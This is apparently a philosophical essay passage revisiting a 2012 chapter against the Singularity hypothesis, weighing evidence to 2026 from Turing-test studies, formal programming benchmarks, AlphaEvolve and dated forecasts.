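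The authors apply the same judgement to useful machines. They expected that computers would soon be able to coordinate the driving of every vehicle on Earth, and said that these would be "just fast processors" with a rather trivial core function. In a footnote they imagine machines that read everyone's email and prevent crimes before they happen. They grant that such machines may be likely, but see nothing fundamentally new in what they would do. Vinge complains that people call such milestones trivial only after machines have reached them.

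In his reply in Eden and colleagues' volume, Vinge agrees that the software of 2012 would not become superhuman if it ran very fast, but he considers this the wrong comparison. He thinks it is harder to accept that a computer could run an intellect equivalent to a human one at all. Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, is a fairly good criterion for that. Vinge asks readers to imagine a machine that passes the test, and then to imagine running it much faster. He calls the result "weak superhumanity" because he believes there would be much more to superhuman intelligence than this.

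Vinge's example is better than the aliens because it adds speed to something already intelligent, whereas the perfect chess method requires no judgement about which moves deserve attention. A machine that thinks as well as a good engineer, but a thousand times faster, could do a year's thinking in about nine hours. It would far outdo the engineer at designing machines, which is the ability that matters in Good's argument. But an average physicist with a thousand years to think might never have discovered relativity, so a fast human-level mind might count as AI+ and still be well short of AI++.

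A more basic problem is that Bringsjord and his co-authors do not specify in their demand how much time the machine or the person has. With unlimited time and paper, a patient clerk can follow the rules of any Turing machine by hand, so no Turing-level machine could compute a function that the clerk cannot, however intelligent it was. If Einstein's mind was at the Turing level, he could not either, and this standard would not separate him from the clerk. If time is limited, speed does change what a machine can compute, and the aliens can do something at chess that people cannot. Bringsjord and his co-authors need a standard by which Einstein is ahead of the clerk but the aliens are not ahead of us, and they don't provide one.

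Some researchers have tried to rank intelligence by computational power. In *A computability argument against superintelligence*, Wiedermann (2012) models cognitive systems as evolving systems that interact with their surroundings and exceed the power of classical Turing machines. He derives an infinite hierarchy of such systems, some of which match human intelligence and some of which surpass it. This is close to the kind of account that Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello demanded. But Wiedermann uses it to argue against superintelligence, so having an account of the difference between these levels does not make P4 more likely.

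People can also often tell that one ability exceeds another without knowing what the difference is. Chess ratings, for example, depend only on the results of games, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%. A spectator who barely knows the rules can learn from the ratings which player is stronger, even if neither player could explain why. Tests of many different abilities could similarly show, though imperfectly, that a machine was more intelligent than people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred, and Chalmers answered that it would at least capture something people care about.

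However, ratings come from games already played, and nobody in 2012 could test a machine that did not exist, so a believer needed some other reason to expect it to do well. A record of steady improvement can be such a reason. Someone who had watched the ratings of chess programs climb for years could reasonably expect a program to overtake the world champion, without knowing how that program would work. Believers in S needed a comparable record for intelligence in general, and if they had none, that is a better objection to P4 than their lack of a theory.

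## What the chapter said machines could not do, and the record to 2026

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello thought that the record of machine performance in 2012 gave believers in the Singularity nothing to rely on. In their chapter in Eden and colleagues' volume, they write that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of" any machine that tries to converse. They also say that no machine could write a program to compute a function from its mathematical specification, even a function simple enough for an introductory programming class. They trace the computational view of the mind back to Aristotle. More than two thousand years later, they say, machines still could not solve problems as well as a mediocre novice, even on hardware so fast that the brain's signals look like "a disoriented caterpillar" by comparison. They conclude that human-level AI looks highly unlikely.

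The examples of the toddler and the programming class support only the claim that P1 is not evident to the senses, so the stronger claim that P1 is not even probable has to rest on the appeal to Aristotle. The chapter is also inconsistent about the trend. It says that we perceive "not the steady advance of computing machines, but their paralysis", yet two pages later it refers to "the current upward march of AI research".

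### Conversation

The remark about toddlers was fair in 2012, when no program could keep up an ordinary conversation for long, but the authors did not think the gap was permanent. A footnote mentions that one of them had conceded in 1992 that a machine would eventually pass the Turing test, though he gave no date. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. The chapter says this prediction fell "completely flat".

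Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each judge hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. Judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and about a third of the time when it was not. Both results meet Turing's standard of 30%. But that standard is low, since judges also chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, 23% of the time.

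In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that there is no single Turing test, and that it would be better to ask whether a system consistently passes many tests with many judges. He distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly chat and accept what they see, from incredulous ones, who know what abilities to probe for. He writes that the general public has clearly accepted language models as intelligent, while incredulous judges generally have not. He compares passing to winning a cooking contest, which depends partly on the judges' tastes.

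In the Mind Matters News podcast *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, Selmer Bringsjord said that the Turing test is meaningless unless it lasts a long time and allows any judge. He also doubted that even two hours of successful conversation would show that a machine thinks.

The comparison with toddlers does not depend on that question, because it concerns skill with language. To expose a language model, an expert usually has to ask questions far beyond a small child, so machines now outperform toddlers in written conversation. *Language and Thought* (2025) claims more broadly that large language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning, beyond memorisation, across many domains, including causation, logic and mathematics. If so, this helps explain why the machines that beat champions at chess and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* before 2012 had done so little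 to close the gap with toddlers.

### Programming

The programming challenge, taken literally, is impossible. The authors ask for a machine that can handle an arbitrary function from natural numbers to natural numbers. Number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define a function d as follows. If program n halts when given the number n, d(n) is its output plus one; otherwise d(n) is 0. No program on the list can compute d, because program n does not output d(n) when given n. There are therefore more functions than programs. Limiting the challenge to functions that somebody can specify would not make it possible, even though there are no more specifications than programs, because the definition of d is itself a specification.

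The fair test uses introductory functions, such as the whole-number square root, where f(n) is the number m for which m² ≤ n < (m + 1)². Vinge, replying in Eden and colleagues' volume, thought the task sounded "doable with 2012-era computers/software", at a level at least competitive with people. For many such functions he was surely right. Whenever a specification lets a computer check whether m is the right answer for n, a simple translator can produce a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until one number passes. Many of these programs would be hopelessly slow, and Bringsjord and his co-authors would probably have called the translator trivial, but their challenge did not require anything more.

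In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on a harder version of the task. They gave the models 12,504 formal specifications and required a program for each, with a proof that the program meets its specification. Software then checked the proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, where the checker fills in much of the proof, and on 27% in Lean, where the model has to write out far more of it. Newer models probably do better.

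Contest problems are also much harder than those in an introductory class. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Contest programs are much shorter than commercial software, but the students who compete are far better programmers than the mediocre novice the chapter used for comparison.

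### Two thousand years of failure

The argument from Aristotle was weak even in 2012. For nearly all of those two thousand years nobody had an electronic computer, so nobody could have built an AI, however good the theory was. Researchers first tried in the 1950s, about sixty years before the chapter. People had also wanted to fly for millennia before the first airplane flew in 1903, and in 1900 that long wait was poor evidence about what would happen in the next decade.

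Bringsjord gave a better version of the argument on the Mind Matters News podcast. The episode came out in December 2022, but he apparently recorded it about a year earlier, before the release of ChatGPT. He said he had heard since his twenties that researchers would soon capture the human mind in mathematical terms, and that after enough failures one must infer inductively that "there's a fundamental problem here". This is a reasonable form of argument, but it implies that later success at the same tasks is evidence for human-level AI.

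Machines can now do several things he said they could not. He said that a machine given one sentence could "absolutely not" write a coherent 500-word story from it, unless it plagiarised. He also said a machine had "no chance" of solving a puzzle about how many apples to add to three and five to reach the seventh prime number. (The seventh prime is 17, so the answer is nine.) Current chatbots do both routinely. He also challenged believers to produce an AI that makes meaningful contributions to mathematics, and said this had "never happened".

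This has since happened. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

These failed examples do not affect Bringsjord's main argument in the podcast. He called the Singularity mathematically impossible, for the reason given in his companion paper, and a machine could solve every open problem in mathematics without going beyond the Turing level. He seems to hold the same view today. On his homepage, which links to a CV dated May 2026, he still announces a forthcoming *Will AI Match (or Even Exceed?) Human Intelligence?* and recommends his paper on hypercomputing minds as a warm-up.

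### Has human-level AI arrived?

In his January 2026 essay, Rapaport wrote that AI had succeeded in the popular sense, because people talked every day to computers that answered their questions and helped solve their problems. In the older sense, AI is the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out, and he thought it had succeeded only in part. He wrote that AI systems still lacked many important features of intelligence and that people could not trust the answers language models gave them.

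Whether these gaps count against P1 depends on the definition of AI. Chalmers requires only average human intelligence, and the average human cannot win programming contests or improve on Strassen, and is not always trustworthy. On that definition, P1 may already be true of intellectual work. Bringsjord and his co-authors ask for AI at the level of human persons. If that includes every important feature of human intelligence, Rapaport's second answer suggests that machines have not reached that level. On either definition, P1 is much more probable than it was in 2012, because it now requires improving machines that already do most of what the chapter said machines could not do.

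### "Just fast processors"

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello might accept all these results and still see nothing fundamentally new. They wanted a difference in the functions that people and AI+ can compute, and any lesser difference could come from "just fast processors". A new mathematical result is not such a difference, because the machine that found it was still computing Turing-computable functions.

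Their example of perfect chess depends on our already knowing a method that would work if a computer were fast enough. Mathematicians also have such a method, which is to write out every possible string of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof, and stop at the first that proves the theorem. If the theorem has a formal proof, this will eventually find it. So if a known but impractical method makes an achievement trivial, every proof that a human mathematician has ever found was trivial too. Bringsjord cannot accept this, because he said in the podcast that the human mind will always be unbeatable in fields including mathematics and logic.

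Speed helps AlphaEvolve test a great many programs, but there are far too many possible programs to test them all. It can avoid an endless search only if its language models propose changes worth testing. Speed alone does not explain how they do that, or how people make discoveries.

Bringsjord has a stricter test, the Lovelace test. The machine must produce something remarkable that its predecessors' work did not anticipate, and the people who know the system best must swear that they have no idea how it did so. He thinks no AI will ever pass if the product has to be rich enough, such as a full-length novel or work at the frontiers of mathematics. AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying matrices may meet the first condition, although it saves only one multiplication. On the second, he says that engineers do know what is inside a machine-learning system, since they chose its data and set up its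 training. But someone can know how a system was trained without knowing how it arrived at a particular idea.

Believers in the Singularity can now point to machines that have overtaken the best people at programming contests and improved on a human result in mathematics, which they could not do in 2012. This record does not supply the general account of AI+ that the chapter demanded. It covers only certain fields, and the gaps Rapaport mentions are a reason not to extend it to all of them.

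### Does AI build better AI?

P2 needs a different kind of evidence because it concerns what AI can do for its own development. AlphaEvolve provides some, since it runs on Google's Gemini language models and has improved the process used to train their successors. Novikov and colleagues also used it to make a piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The effect was small, and faster training does not by itself make a model more intelligent. People also chose the problem and wrote the tests. In the chapter's version of P2, AI creates AI+, whereas here AI helped people create better AI. This is still some evidence for P2, and there was almost none in 2012.

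### The dated forecasts

The four forecasts that the chapter lists now stand as follows.

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction, according to Chalmers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2000 | An ultraintelligent machine | Failed |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | A singularity | Failed |
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open; true in some fields |
| Kurzweil | 2030 | Human-level AI | Open; arguably close |

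If all four were forecasts of S, as the chapter says, the last two would probably fail as well. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, doubts that there will ever be a single moment that our descendants call the Singularity, and says that if there is, it will not come this decade. He points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress has been much faster on some than on others. Kurzweil could still be right about 2030, because human-level AI is only the first step.

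Failed dates are a good reason to distrust the people who set them. They say less about S, which has until 2112.

### Thorstad's demand for evidence

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more modest case than Bringsjord's, without asking for deductive proof or appealing to hypercomputing minds. He argues that the idea of machines improving themselves until they are far more intelligent than people assumes very fast and sustained growth, that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom has provided it. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, computer chips kept doubling in density for decades, but economists estimate that each doubling came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

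A believer could reply that chip companies had to hire people, whereas AI researchers can be copied. If the number of researchers grows with the supply of computers, progress might continue even as each idea becomes harder to find. But the copies would still have to share computing power for their experiments, which weakens the reply. Efficiency gains like AlphaEvolve's would ease the shortage of computing power, but they would have to be much larger than 1%.

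Thorstad's argument is most relevant to P3, and to P2 if AI+ has to arrive quickly. Like any argument against an intelligence explosion, it does not rule out S.

### Justified then, or justified now?

The successes of machines since 2012 cannot show that someone who believed S in that year was justified, but they are some evidence of how good his method was. If a trainer who studies the horses keeps winning his bets, we learn that he was reading real signs, which we could not learn from one win by a man who bet on a dream. In his 2012 reply, Vinge wrote that he expected automation gradually to take over more of what only humans had been able to do, and teams of people and computers to become ever more powerful. He was right, and he had reached this view by watching trends and milestones, the method he recommended to Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello.

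Given steady progress in hardware and machine victories over human champions in chess and on *Jeopardy!*, a well-informed person in 2012 could reasonably have thought human-level AI somewhat more likely than not by 2112. But human-level AI is much less than the Singularity (S), and nobody had observed an AI contributing much to the design of a better one, still less AI+ producing AI++. Someone could think S quite possible without going far beyond this evidence, but could not be confident of it. The chapter's complaint about confident believers was therefore fair, even if "fideist" was the wrong name for their mistake.

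Today's believer has far more evidence, though more for some premises than others. Suppose he assigns a probability of 0.95 to P1, 0.8 to AI+ given AI, and 0.6 to AI++ given AI+. The chance that all three hold is then about 0.46. He could raise his estimate of S somewhat by allowing for people and machines building AI++ together, but he would have to lower it to allow for the deadline. The 0.6 is the hardest to defend, because no test so far has measured anything as far above human intelligence as AI++ has to be.
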